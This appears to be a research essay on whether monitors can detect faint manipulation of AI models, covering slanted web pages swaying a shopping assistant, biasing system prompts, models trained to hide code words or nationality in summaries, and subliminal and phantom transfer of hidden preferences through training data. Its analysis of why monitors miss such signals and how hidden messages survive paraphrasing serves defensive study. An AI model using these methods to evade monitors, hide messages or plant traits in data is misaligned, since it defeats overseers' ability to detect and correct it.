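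Other datasets changed far more. In *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008), Efron gives these results for two studies of gene activity:

| Study | Genes tested | Discoveries, theoretical null | Discoveries, empirical null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3,226 | 107 | 0 |
| HIV | 7,680 | 22 | 180 |

One of the causes he considers has the same mathematical form as the limit on detecting a slant. Patients differ in age, health and earlier treatment, and a researcher who doesn't record these things can't correct for them. In Efron's simplified model, with $n$ patients in each group and a hidden effect of variance $\sigma^2$, the null distribution becomes wider by a factor of

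$$\sqrt{1+\frac{n\sigma^2}{2}}.$$

For large $n$, this factor grows as fast as the signal, so adding patients eventually stops helping. For the tokens, the factor is $\sqrt{1+0.0225\,n}$. At 1,000 tokens it is 4.8, which reduces the excess from 3.2 standard deviations to 0.65.

Shuffling the data, a common way to construct a null distribution, doesn't reveal the problem. When Efron randomly re-paired the HIV patients' treatments with their mutations, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.97, although the central peak of the real data was wider than 1. A monitor's builder who shuffled words between innocent pages would make a similar mistake, because shuffling breaks up each author's habits and the shuffled pages would vary much less than real ones. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) adds that correlation between genes can by itself make the null distribution too wide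 or too narrow, and that shuffling misses this too.

### What a page can reveal about its own baseline

A monitor could apply Efron's idea within a single page, using the page's own scores as the baseline. Donoho and Jin did this with two sets of gene data, subtracting the mean of all the scores and dividing by their standard deviation before applying higher criticism. On a web page, the same step would remove a cheerful author's general warmth, but a few strongly slanted phrases would still stand out.

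But the step also removes any slant that affects every phrase equally. If all 1,000 scores are 0.1 too high, the page's mean is too, and subtracting it leaves no excess to detect. Efron's method assumes that at most about 10% of the cases are interesting. Without such an assumption, we can't tell from the data which scores belong to the null distribution.

On the grinder page, a monitor could make a finer comparison by scoring the sentences about Bellwood and those about its rivals separately, then taking the difference. An author who is warm about everything would have a difference near zero, so this removes one large source of innocent variation. The difference would still reflect both a manipulative slant towards Bellwood and a sincere belief that Bellwood's grinder is the best.

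Estimating the null distribution also reduces precision. Efron simulated 1,500 scores, about 10% of which had a real effect. Near the cutoff for reporting scores, estimating the null made the standard error of the estimated false discovery rate two to three times larger. He assumed that the null distribution was normal. Tian and colleagues assume only that errors are symmetric, but they call dependence between tests "a formidable challenge". *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) also describes the theory of correlated scores as incomplete.

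### Comparing like with like

The other way to estimate the null distribution is to use a collection of innocent texts. If the monitor compares a product page only with other product pages of similar length in the same language, some of the variation disappears.

Sorting texts by genre, topic and language would have to remove nearly all of the variance between innocent averages to make detection reliable. If these categories together explained 75% of that variance, the standard deviation would fall from 0.15 to 0.075, and the highest possible excess would double to 1.33 standard deviations. At a false positive rate of 5%, the power for a very long text would rise from 16% to 38%. For power to reach 80%, the categories would have to explain 93% of the variance for a very long text, or 97% for a text of 1,000 tokens.

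Narrow categories require many reference texts. Twenty genres, ten languages and five length ranges make 1,000 categories. At 100 innocent texts per category, the monitor's owner would have to collect 100,000 texts, and a threshold for a 1% false positive rate would still depend on the one or two highest scores in each category.

The texts the monitor learns from also have to be free of manipulation. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a 2000 study of computer security, Axelsson warns that an attacker may gradually teach a self-learning detector that attacks are normal behaviour. With product pages, this could happen without an attacker, because a typical collection would contain plenty of marketing copy. The monitor would learn, correctly, that a moderate slant is ordinary.

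### Higher criticism when scores are correlated

Dependence between sentences matters less for detecting scattered cues if it fades quickly with distance. Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*, report that short-range dependence has no first-order effect on higher criticism. If sentences resemble only their immediate neighbours, that resemblance should therefore do little to hide the cues.

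When scores are strongly dependent, the higher criticism test performs as if it had only one score from each large block of data. Suppose a text has 1,000 units in blocks of ten, and the units within each block score nearly alike, perhaps because each paragraph has its own tone. The test then has about 100 effective units. To perform as well as it would with six cues among 100 independent units, it needs about 60 cues among the 1,000. If the dependence extends across the whole text, the test has only one effective unit.

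Strong dependence can also make detection easier for a different test. If neighbouring scores are almost equal in innocent text, a cue produces a sudden jump, and Hall and Jin show that a test based on differences between neighbours can detect even very small signals. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) develops this idea into a general method that uses the pattern of correlation to improve detection. If the noise is perfectly correlated, it is the same everywhere and the tester can remove it.

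Both methods require some knowledge of how the scores depend on one another. Text also suits them less well than their best case, because scores vary from word to word even when the author's tone is constant. In the example with a correlation of 0.022, subtracting one score from its neighbour removes the shared tone but leaves nearly all of the noise. It also removes any slant applied equally to every word.

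### Why a perfect model of innocent text is not enough

Even if these problems were solved and a monitor had the exact probability of every innocent text, it would still need a rule for which texts to flag. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows why the obvious rule, flagging the least probable texts, can fail.

There are infinitely many ways to divide a distribution into a normal 95% and an abnormal 5%. A monitor could flag the 5% of product pages that praise Bellwood most, the 5% that are rudest about it, or the 5% with the most exclamation marks. All three rules have the same false positive rate, and the distribution of innocent pages gives no reason to prefer one of them.

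Flagging pages as suspicious because they have low probability often disagrees with common sense. Suppose innocent authors use the more expected of two words 60% of the time at each of 100 places. The single most probable page has the expected word in all 100 places, but innocent authors almost never write that page because they typically use the expected word about 60 times.

Le Lan and Dinh describe an image in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black, a few are white, and even fewer are a single shade of dark grey. To people, the white pixels stand out. A method based on probability density picks only the grey ones as outliers, because the black pixels cover so many shades that each shade is no more probable than white.

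They prove that re-expressing continuous data, such as measurements, can give the points almost any ranking by density, even when no information is lost. The proof doesn't apply directly to text, but text has a similar problem because its probabilities depend on arbitrary choices, such as how to divide it into tokens.

For example, suppose innocent authors describe a grinder as "heavy" 40% of the time, "solid" 30% and "sturdy" 30%. "Heavy" is the most probable word. But if the monitor groups "solid" and "sturdy" as favourable words, their combined probability is 60%, and "heavy" becomes the less probable choice even though the page hasn't changed.

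A ratio between two probabilities avoids this difficulty, because re-expressing the data changes both by the same factor. But Le Lan and Dinh describe the second probability as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. For a monitor, that means guessing how manipulators write. A directed test requires this guess, and even a very good model of innocent text doesn't supply it.

### One attack in ten thousand

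A good test can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one text in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor has a power of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million texts, it catches 80 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 harmless texts, so only about 0.8% of its alarms are real.

Axelsson made this argument about programs that look for break-ins on computer networks. He describes a small installation that records a million actions a day, about 20 of which belong to break-ins. Even a program that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He cites research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills that suggests most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

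This table shows what a monitor with 80% power would need if one text in 10,000 is an attack and scores follow a normal distribution:

| False positive rate | False alarms per million texts | Share of alarms that are real | Excess needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% | 3.2 standard deviations |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7% | 3.9 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 44% | 4.6 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 89% | 5.1 |

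If scores were independent and the null distribution known, the monitor could detect the shift in the last row by collecting more scores. A shift of 0.1 per score would reach an excess of 5.1 after about 2,600 scores, compared with 1,000 for the first row. But if innocent averages vary by 0.15, the excess never passes 0.67, however many scores the monitor collects. At that excess and a false positive rate of 0.01%, the monitor would catch about one attack in 900.

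Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. A tester needs about 100,000 innocent texts to see even ten false alarms at a rate of 0.01%, and the normal distribution may be inaccurate for such rare scores.

A second check on the flagged texts would help if it used different evidence. With the first check's 80% power and 1% false positive rate, and with independent errors, it would flag 64 attacks and 100 innocent texts, so 39% of the final alarms would be real. A second check for the same slant would do much worse, because the innocent texts that the first check flagged are the most slanted ones.

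How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged pages. Sending 10,000 pages to a human reviewer to find 80 attacks is probably hopeless. A shopping assistant that can read another page about coffee grinders loses little by skipping 1% of harmless pages.

### A hostile slant and an honest one

The figure of one in 10,000 is for hostile texts. Slanted texts are much more common, because honest people also write to persuade. Suppose that among 10,000 pages about grinders, one is by a manipulator, 100 are by people who sincerely prefer Bellwood's, and all 101 writers choose their words in the same way. A monitor that flagged every slanted page and no neutral ones would raise 101 alarms, and only one would be for the manipulator's page.

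Better statistics on the wording can't improve on this. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{page})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{page})}=\frac{P(\text{page}\mid\text{hostile})}{P(\text{page}\mid\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

If the two kinds of author write alike, the first factor on the right equals 1 for every page. The odds then stay at 1 to 100 unless the monitor has other evidence, such as a false claim about the grinder.

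Efron's work on hidden variables has a similar ambiguity. In his model, some unknown factor makes the treated patients differ from the others. The difference is a discovery if it would recur in a repeat of the study and noise if it wouldn't, but the data from one study look the same either way. In the study of HIV drugs, about 29% of the effects were small but apparently not zero. Counting them as interesting would have raised the number of findings to about 174 of 444, so Efron leaves the definition of "interesting" to the scientist.

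A monitor's owner faces the same kind of choice when deciding which pages to include in the null distribution. If it includes only neutral pages, the monitor detects advocacy and flags honest enthusiasts along with manipulators. Adding the enthusiasts' pages makes a manipulator look normal if the manipulator's writing is no more slanted than theirs.

The monitor could avoid the question of motive by reporting how strongly a page favors a product and letting the assistant discount the page accordingly. That would partly protect the assistant, since the same words influence it equally whoever wrote them. But the assistant shouldn't discount the two pages equally. A person who tried four grinders and became enthusiastic about one has learned something useful to a buyer, while a manipulator would have praised Bellwood's grinder whatever it was like.

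## Must a manipulation that works leave a trace?

Despite these obstacles, there is a strong argument that manipulation can't be both effective and undetectable. Manipulation that works has to change what the target does, and a monitor could in principle detect anything the target reacts to.

### The target as a test

Suppose a monitor first shows each text to a copy of the target and flags the text if the copy makes the choice an attacker would want. In the system-prompt experiment by Shah and colleagues, Gemma chose options it normally disfavoured in 3% of runs without an added prompt, and in 58% after the most effective prompts that had passed a monitor. If these were the rates for clean and attacked texts, the monitor would have a false positive rate of 3% and a power of 58%. The total variation distance between the distributions of clean and attacked texts is the largest gap between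 power and false positive rate that any test can achieve, so it would be at least 0.55.

The proof is short. Let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the probabilities of text $x$ among clean and attacked texts, and let $a(x)$ be the probability that the target makes the choice after reading $x$. The difference between the two choice rates is

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,a(x)-\sum_x P(x)\,a(x)=\sum_x \big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)\,a(x)\;\le\!\!\sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)}\!\!\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

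The inequality holds because $a(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when $a(x)$ is 1 wherever $Q$ exceeds $P$ and 0 everywhere else. The final sum equals the total variation distance because both distributions sum to 1, which makes the total excess of $Q$ over $P$ equal to the total shortfall.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) explains that processing data can only make it harder to tell which of two distributions the data came from. *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) also states the inequality for randomised algorithms, which covers a language model that samples its answers. In *Beyond Blackwell*, van Rooyen (2026) describes how, in decision theory, someone with the original evidence can always add the noise themselves and so do at least as well as someone who sees only the noisy version. Likewise, anyone who has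 the text can run the target on it.

By the same inequality, if no test's power can exceed its false positive rate by more than 10 points, no attack can shift the target's choices by more than 10 points. This explains why the best test's advantage and the rise in Bellwood's share of the choices were both about 8 points in the earlier example of 20 cues among 10,000 places.

### What the argument leaves open

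The argument is about distributions of texts, but a monitor often has to judge a single text. The counsellor prompt that reversed Gemma's choice of cloud service came from a request for neutral prompts. A company could have adopted it innocently, and an attacker would only be more likely to choose it.

The 3% baseline comes from runs without an added prompt, so part of the rise to 58% reflects the presence of a prompt, which a monitor could detect without statistics. With a random surviving prompt, the rate was 15%. Using that as the baseline reduces the guaranteed distance from 0.55 to 0.43.

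A manipulation can work without leaving a trace in what the monitor sees if the target's choice also depends on something the monitor can't see. Suppose one prompt sways the target only on questions about suppliers, another only on questions about software, and the two types of question are equally common. Innocent users pair prompts and questions at random, so half of the pairings sway the target. An attacker who knows the question always uses the matching prompt, which sways the target every time. The choice rates differ by 50 percentage points, yet each prompt makes up half of the clean texts and half of the attacked ones. A monitor that sees only the prompts therefore has no evidence of the attack, while one that also sees the questions can detect the matching.

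A key that only the attacker and the target hold has the same effect. The inequality then applies to the text and the key together.

The proof provides one usable test, running a copy of the target model, but using it requires knowing which model will read the text, what question it will be asked and which choice to watch for. The test may also be too weak. If one text in 10,000 is an attack, a false positive rate of 3% and a power of 58% mean that only about one alarm in 500 is real. A better test may exist, but the inequality doesn't identify it.

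### The most persuasive of 100 honest texts

An attacker can influence a target without writing anything. Suppose someone collects 100 pages by honest authors, picks the one that favours Bellwood most persuasively and shows it to a shopping assistant. The attacker can pick page $x$ only if it is among the 100, and the probability of that is at most 100 times the probability $P(x)$ that a single honest author writes it:

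$$Q(x)\;\le\;1-\big(1-P(x)\big)^{100}\;\le\;100\,P(x).$$

The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 100 for every page. If one page in 10,000 is an attack, no page has more than about a 1% probability of being one.

Developers of language models use the same procedure, called best-of-$n$ sampling, to get better answers. A model writes $n$ answers and a scoring program keeps the best. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same bound. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact ratio, which is $nF^{\,n-1}$ if no two texts tie, where $F$ is the share of natural texts that score lower.

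| Page is more persuasive than | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| All other honest pages | 100 | 1.0% |
| 99% of honest pages | 37 | 0.4% |
| 95% of honest pages | 0.6 | 0.006% |

The distributions are very different. A monitor that ranked pages exactly as the attacker does could flag the most persuasive 4.5% of them and catch 99% of the attacks, so the total variation distance is about 0.945. But nearly all its alarms would be false, because attacks are rare. Stricter thresholds don't solve this. Flagging only the top 0.1% would catch fewer than 10% of the attacks, and still only about 1% of the flagged pages would be attacks.

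Selection can also have a large effect on the target. If 3% of honest pages always sway the target and the rest never do, about 59% of random sets of 29 pages contain at least one that sways it. Selecting such a page whenever one is present is enough to produce the whole rise from 3% to 58%, although no page has a likelihood ratio above 29.

Shah and colleagues ran an experiment close to this. About 60 prompts per question passed their screening, and they reported the most effective one. If innocent users picked at random from the same 60, the likelihood ratio for the chosen prompt would be 60, and the probability that it was an attack would be 0.6%.

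The bound no longer holds if the attacker edits the chosen page or draws on a source that innocent writers don't use. A monitor may also have evidence from outside the text, such as a publisher's history of what seems to be always choosing the only glowing review.

### Removing a passage

The target's reaction would give a monitor with unlimited skill no information beyond the text it already has. Real monitors are limited, and *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that computation can make information easier for a limited reader to use. Running the target is such a computation, and it could expose manipulation that the monitor would never recognise by reading.

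Some defences already use a model's reactions, but they look for commands. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes one that shows a text to a model and treats the text as suspicious if the model then tries to use a tool, such as one that sends email. *AttriGuard* (2026) compares an agent's action with those of a "shadow" agent and blocks harmful operations that neither the shadow agent's actions nor the user's task explain. The grinder page would pass both checks because the user asked for a grinder recommendation.

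A more general method is to run the target with and without a passage. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines a passage's influence by whether removing it changes the answer, regardless of which answer is right. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses the method to detect planted commands, on the reasoning that a successful command must override the user's request and so will have an unusually large influence.

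Faint cues have no such passage. If each of the 20 cues in the earlier example adds 0.1 to the log-odds, removing one lowers the probability that the assistant picks Bellwood only from 88.1% to 87.0%. A monitor would need about 7,300 runs with the cue and as many without it for that difference to reach two standard errors. Reading the probabilities directly from the model avoids the sampling noise, but many innocent words would presumably change the probability just as much.

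The method is also slow. A document with $m$ parts takes $m+1$ runs (*Jevidence*, 2026), so checking 100 phrases takes 101. *Jevidence* also describes an alternative that tests random subsets of the document and fits a linear model to the answers, much as Boix-Adsera and Tessler did with their prompts. However, the fit is sparse, which means it assumes that only a few parts account for the answer, and that assumption is wrong for a slant that runs through the whole page.

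### Honest information changes decisions too

A monitor could instead remove the whole page and measure the total effect. But a useful page should also change the assistant's answer. If an honest reviewer reports that a rival's grinder broke within a month, the assistant has a good reason to prefer Bellwood's.

This already causes false alarms in tests for planted commands. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reconstructed CausalArmor's test from its published description, because the code wasn't available, and applied it to 26 decisions that involved no attack. It triggered the defence on 18 of them, and the defence rewrote 53 of the 96 passages it could have altered. The rewriting took about 2.4 seconds per affected decision. CausalArmor's own code may behave differently, and the agents may still have completed their tasks. Even so, a large influence on a decision is weak evidence of an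 attack.

### Paraphrasing the text

Paraphrasing looks like a way to separate the effect of a page's facts from the effect of its wording. The monitor has another model rewrite the page, then checks whether the target's choice changes. If the facts are the same, any change should come from how the page was written.

Harmless rewording also affects models, which makes manipulation harder to detect. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested prompts containing two conflicting instructions of equal authority. Rewording only the phrase that connected the instructions shifted the distribution of the model's choices by an average total variation distance of 0.032, compared with 0.283 for changing how the prompt framed them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), an alternative wording produced a significant change in 10% of comparisons, against 37% for a change in the deployment setting. Some models are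 even more sensitive. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which paraphrasing a political statement reversed a model's verdict on it. A monitor would have to measure this background variation in its own target model before it could interpret a change.

A more serious difficulty is that the slant may survive paraphrasing. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and to decide from a summary whether to accept the applicant. The correct decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, but the summaries could not mention nationality. They taught the model to convey nationality in six other ways, and it then made the right decision every time. An applicant's finances alone gave the right answer only about 70% of the time. The table shows the model's accuracy after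 a second model paraphrased the summaries, with either mild or aggressive instructions.

| How the summary conveyed nationality | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
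| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The last row most resembles the grinder page. An unfavourable summary might present an applicant's education as overqualification, and a faithful paraphrase keeps that judgment because it is part of the meaning. Similarly, replacing "fiddly" with "awkward to adjust" on the grinder page leaves the competitor's settings looking just as bad.

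The aggressive paraphrases also damaged relevant content in 16% of the summaries checked, for example by turning annual expenses into monthly ones. Anwar and colleagues then tested them on ordinary summaries with no hidden signal, using a model trained on such summaries. Paraphrasing raised the model's accuracy from 71% to 74% on applicants it should have accepted but lowered it from 67% to 59% on those it should have rejected, probably because vaguer figures hid the applicants' problems. A monitor that looks for changed decisions might therefore flag the original text when the paraphrase caused the change.

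### Two influence scores

Shah and colleagues tested two scores that estimate a text's influence without waiting for the target's full answer. The first is the mean difference in conditional log-probabilities, or MDCL. It compares how probable a model finds the text with and without a suspected secret instruction $s$:

$$\mathrm{MDCL}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(r_t\mid s,q,r_{<t})-\log p(r_t\mid q,r_{<t})\Big],$$

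where $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the tokens of the text and $q$ is the request that the writer was answering. This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, divided by the text's length. If the monitor knew the instruction and the model that wrote the text, it would therefore have the ingredients for Neyman and Pearson's best test, at the cost of two passes through the model.

The second score, the persona vector projection (PVP), uses the model's internal activations. The monitor collects example texts with and without a trait, such as a taste for risk, and averages each group's activations at one layer of the network. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents the trait. The score measures how far a new text's activations point in that direction.

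Both scores were effective on the worked examples that had changed the answers of Google's Gemini models, even though every one of those examples had passed a monitor with a perfect score. Shah and colleagues mixed them with ordinary examples and ranked the whole collection by score. The 20 highest-scoring examples increased the share of misaligned answers, while the 20 lowest left it close to normal. PVP was more reliable than MDCL. The scores came from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, so a monitor may not need access to the target model. The scoring did require knowing which trait to look for, and Shah and colleagues did not measure false positive rates.

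For the neutral-looking system prompts, they used a different version of MDCL that measures how much a prompt raises the log-probability of one option's name. They compared it with PVP and with a simpler score, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two options. If a score measures influence well, its top-ranked prompt should sway the target. The table shows how often Gemma chose an option it normally disfavoured after reading each score's top-ranked prompt. The set of questions differs slightly from the one behind the 58% figure.

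| Prompt | Disfavoured option chosen |
|---|---|
| Random surviving prompt | 17% |
| Ranked first by MDCL | 28% |
| Ranked first by PVP (two versions) | 48% and 49% |
| Ranked first by difference between options | 50% |
| Most effective prompt in hindsight | 64% |

MDCL did poorly here, correlating at only 0.23 with Gemma's actual choices. On Qwen3.6-27B its correlation was about zero, while the difference between options reached a correlation of 0.57. Shah and colleagues suspect Qwen's unusual architecture is responsible. MDCL's design may also contribute, since a prompt that makes both options more probable raises the score without favouring either.

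PVP needs much more preparation. For these prompts, Shah and colleagues had to fit a separate direction for each question, using Gemma's recorded choices on that question. Those records already show which of the tested prompts sway the target, so PVP would help only with new prompts. Adding the direction to Gemma's activations also produced no statistically significant change, so the direction may not be what drives the choice.

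Training a model on lists of numbers could give it a preference for a certain animal if the lists were written by another copy that had been told to love that animal. MDCL identified the most influential lists, but PVP again failed, presumably because numbers don't express the trait in a form that resembles the example texts.

The methods need very different amounts of computing time. Gemma took about 30 minutes to calculate the log-probabilities for all 10,000 pairings of prompt and question. The more compute-intensive version of PVP took about 13 minutes on three high-end processors, but it first needed 250,000 answers from Gemma, which took four to eight hours to generate on four such processors.

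### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose comparing two readers. One is the receiver, a model that may know how to decode a hidden message. The other is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, called the sentinel. Both attempt the same task with and without the text, and the steganographic gap is the difference between their improvements:

$$\Delta=\big(U_{\text{rec}}^{\text{with}}-U_{\text{rec}}^{\text{without}}\big)-\big(U_{\text{sen}}^{\text{with}}-U_{\text{sen}}^{\text{without}}\big),$$

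where $U$ is a measure of success such as accuracy. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives the share of the benefit that the sentinel misses.

In one experiment, a model learned to track a series of coin flips with code words, writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that had learned none of the code words missed 92% of the benefit, while one that had learned half of them missed only 29%.

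This method has the considerable advantage of needing no null distribution. It can expose a message that is statistically identical to innocent text, provided the receiver has the key and acts on the message during the test. Anwar and colleagues also connect the gap to total variation distance. The sentinel misses exactly $1-\mathrm{TV}$ of the benefit when the task is to tell coded texts from clean ones, the receiver always succeeds, and the sentinel uses the best possible test.

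The monitor must choose a task with known right answers, and a poor choice can make it miss the message. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some message produces no gap on any of them but produces one on another task. A message's effect may also depend on a fact missing from the test, such as a date or whether the model believes it is being evaluated. Adding tasks always leaves fewer possible messages undetected, but each added task requires more answers from the models. In most of the experiments, both models answered each question ten times for each of five texts, for a total of 100 answers per question, not counting those given without a text.

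False alarms can arise just because the sentinel is worse at the task. In the loan experiment, a sentinel reading summaries with coded headings was right only 48% of the time, because the summaries' style was unfamiliar to it and it accepted nearly every applicant. Asking it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding raised its accuracy to 65%, which removed about a third of the apparent gap.

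Shah and colleagues found another source of error when they asked models to write system prompts that would secretly lead them to choose a particular word from four. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a prompt that made it choose "village" every time. One sentinel, Claude Sonnet, already chose "village" every time without the prompt, so the prompt could not raise its rate. The gap therefore looked almost perfect whether or not the prompt would otherwise have influenced Sonnet.

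The main problem for the grinder page is that the gap measures secrecy rather than influence. Anwar and colleagues trained another model to write loan summaries in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality. Both this model and the untrained original could use the tone to predict the decision with about 88% accuracy. The original improved more, so the gap was negative. A shopping assistant and its sentinel would likewise both treat "solid" as more favorable than "heavy", and if the page influenced them equally, the gap would be zero.

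## Does pooling many texts reveal what one text hides?

A monitor that can't judge one page about coffee grinders may still be able to judge sixty of them together. In the earlier example, a slant of 0.1 per token disappeared among the differences between innocent authors, whose averages varied by 0.15, and a longer page didn't help. More pages do help if each has a different author, because the authors' differences then largely cancel. For $m$ pages of 1,000 tokens each, the excess in standard deviations is

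$$\frac{0.1\sqrt m}{\sqrt{0.15^2+1/1000}}\approx 0.65\sqrt m .$$

A monitor that pools 15 pages detects manipulation 80% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%. Pooling 62 pages gives the same detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.001%, even if no single page looks unusual.

### What holds a group together

For pooling to help, the pages must share the source of the slant and little else, as when one company pays sixty different reviewers. Pooling sixty pages by one cheerful reviewer doesn't average out the cheerfulness, because it is in all of them. If half of the variance between innocent pages comes from their authors' lasting habits, the excess for one author never passes 0.94 standard deviations, however many pages the monitor collects.

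Innocent pages in the group also weaken the signal. If only one page in ten belongs to the campaign, the monitor needs about 1,450 pages instead of 15.

A monitor that doesn't know who is behind the pages could group them by product. But honest reviewers will also lean toward Bellwood's grinder if it is good. Suppose this honest lean differs between products by 0.05 per token. As pages are added, the excess then levels off at 2 standard deviations and the power at 64%, up from 16% for a single page.

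### How much of the scientific literature had machine help?

Pooling many texts has worked well for detecting whether language models helped write scientific papers, which is nearly impossible to tell from a single paper. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they compared the share of 2024 abstracts that contained it with the share they expected from 2021 and 2022 data, because ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, whereas no word had exceeded its expected share by one point in any year from 2013 to 2019.

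If language models caused the excess, they must have processed at least 5.2% of the abstracts. Pooling words as well as texts raises this minimum. Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer marker words and found an excess of 13.6 percentage points. Ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave an excess of 13.4 points. The two sets share no words, so the agreement is reassuring, though both results depend on the same extrapolation. The method can't show whether a model processed any individual abstract.

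In 2024, Liang and colleagues used language models to write sample texts, measured the word frequencies, and calculated which mixture of human and machine writing would match the published papers. The result depends heavily on the models and prompts used to produce the samples. For computer-science abstracts from early 2024, their method put the share of machine writing at 18%, and a similar method by Geng and Trotta put it at 35%.

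Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, avoid machine-written samples and correct a bias in the excess-word method. Some machine-assisted papers would have contained the marker words anyway, so the excess understates the number of such papers. Let $\beta$ be the share of papers with machine help, $p_H$ and $p_L$ the frequencies of a word in papers without and with such help, and $q$ the frequency in all papers. Then

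$$q=(1-\beta)\,p_H+\beta\,p_L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta=\frac{q-p_H}{p_L-p_H}\ge\frac{q-p_H}{1-p_H}.$$

The inequality holds because $p_L$, which nobody can observe, is at most 1. In December 2025, half of all abstracts contained "these", but the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted a third. The excess is 17 points, and the formula raises the minimum to 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues then replaced the single word with a set of marker words large enough that nearly every machine-assisted text contains at least one. This makes $p_L$ almost 1 and the minimum almost equal to the true share. They rejected sets so large that most human texts would also match, because such sets make the estimate unstable. They estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers were machine-assisted in December 2025. In simulations with 100,000 documents a year, the method came within two percentage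 points of the true share.

The word "these" is a faint cue in a single abstract. If 68% of abstracts had machine help, the word must appear in about 58% of those and 33% of the others, so finding it in an abstract less than doubles the odds of machine help. But across the roughly 10,000 papers published in a month, the share of abstracts containing "these" varies by chance by only about half a point, so an excess of 17 points is far too large to be chance.

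A large sample doesn't protect against a wrong baseline. Scientists may have picked up words like "delves" from language models, or started to avoid them, and a baseline projected from the trend up to 2022 wouldn't account for either habit. Holzwarth and colleagues expect these effects to be small. A mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley supports that expectation, with over 70% of respondents using language models for writing assistance. Few monitors will have such favourable conditions, with a known date before which hardly any text was suspect and a very common signal that most writers had no reason to hide.

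### Traits hidden in numbers

Datasets for training language models are a harder case because they can contain thousands of examples that each look harmless but together change a model's behaviour. Cloud and colleagues reported a surprising example, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a "student" model on those numbers alone. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect is reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers have also found it in small open models from Alibaba and Google.

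Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues tried several ways to find the trait in the teacher's output. Neither language models acting as judges nor models that read hundreds or thousands of the examples at once found it, and the other methods failed too.

Hadley and Gultepe's own experiment suggests a reason. When they added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Meta's Llama. Noise should weaken meaningful associations that a clever reader could notice, such as a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe infer that the signal travels largely through accidental connections that the two models share. The shared weights would then work much like a watermark's key. This would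 explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, and why the student usually has to start as a copy of the teacher.

### Filters that judge one example at a time

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, produced a similar effect with ordinary English, and the effect carried over between unrelated models. A teacher model with a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote short answers to 52,000 everyday instructions. Two filters then removed every answer that hinted at the subject. One question asked what an API is, and the answer "A software intermediary" passed both filters.

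Students trained on similar answers from an unbiased teacher almost never named these subjects as favourites. The next table shows how often students named them after training on the biased answers. For the comparison columns, the researchers removed a random tenth of the data, which should have no effect. For the other columns, a different model paraphrased every answer.

| Subject | GPT-4.1, comparison | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, comparison | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased |
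|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

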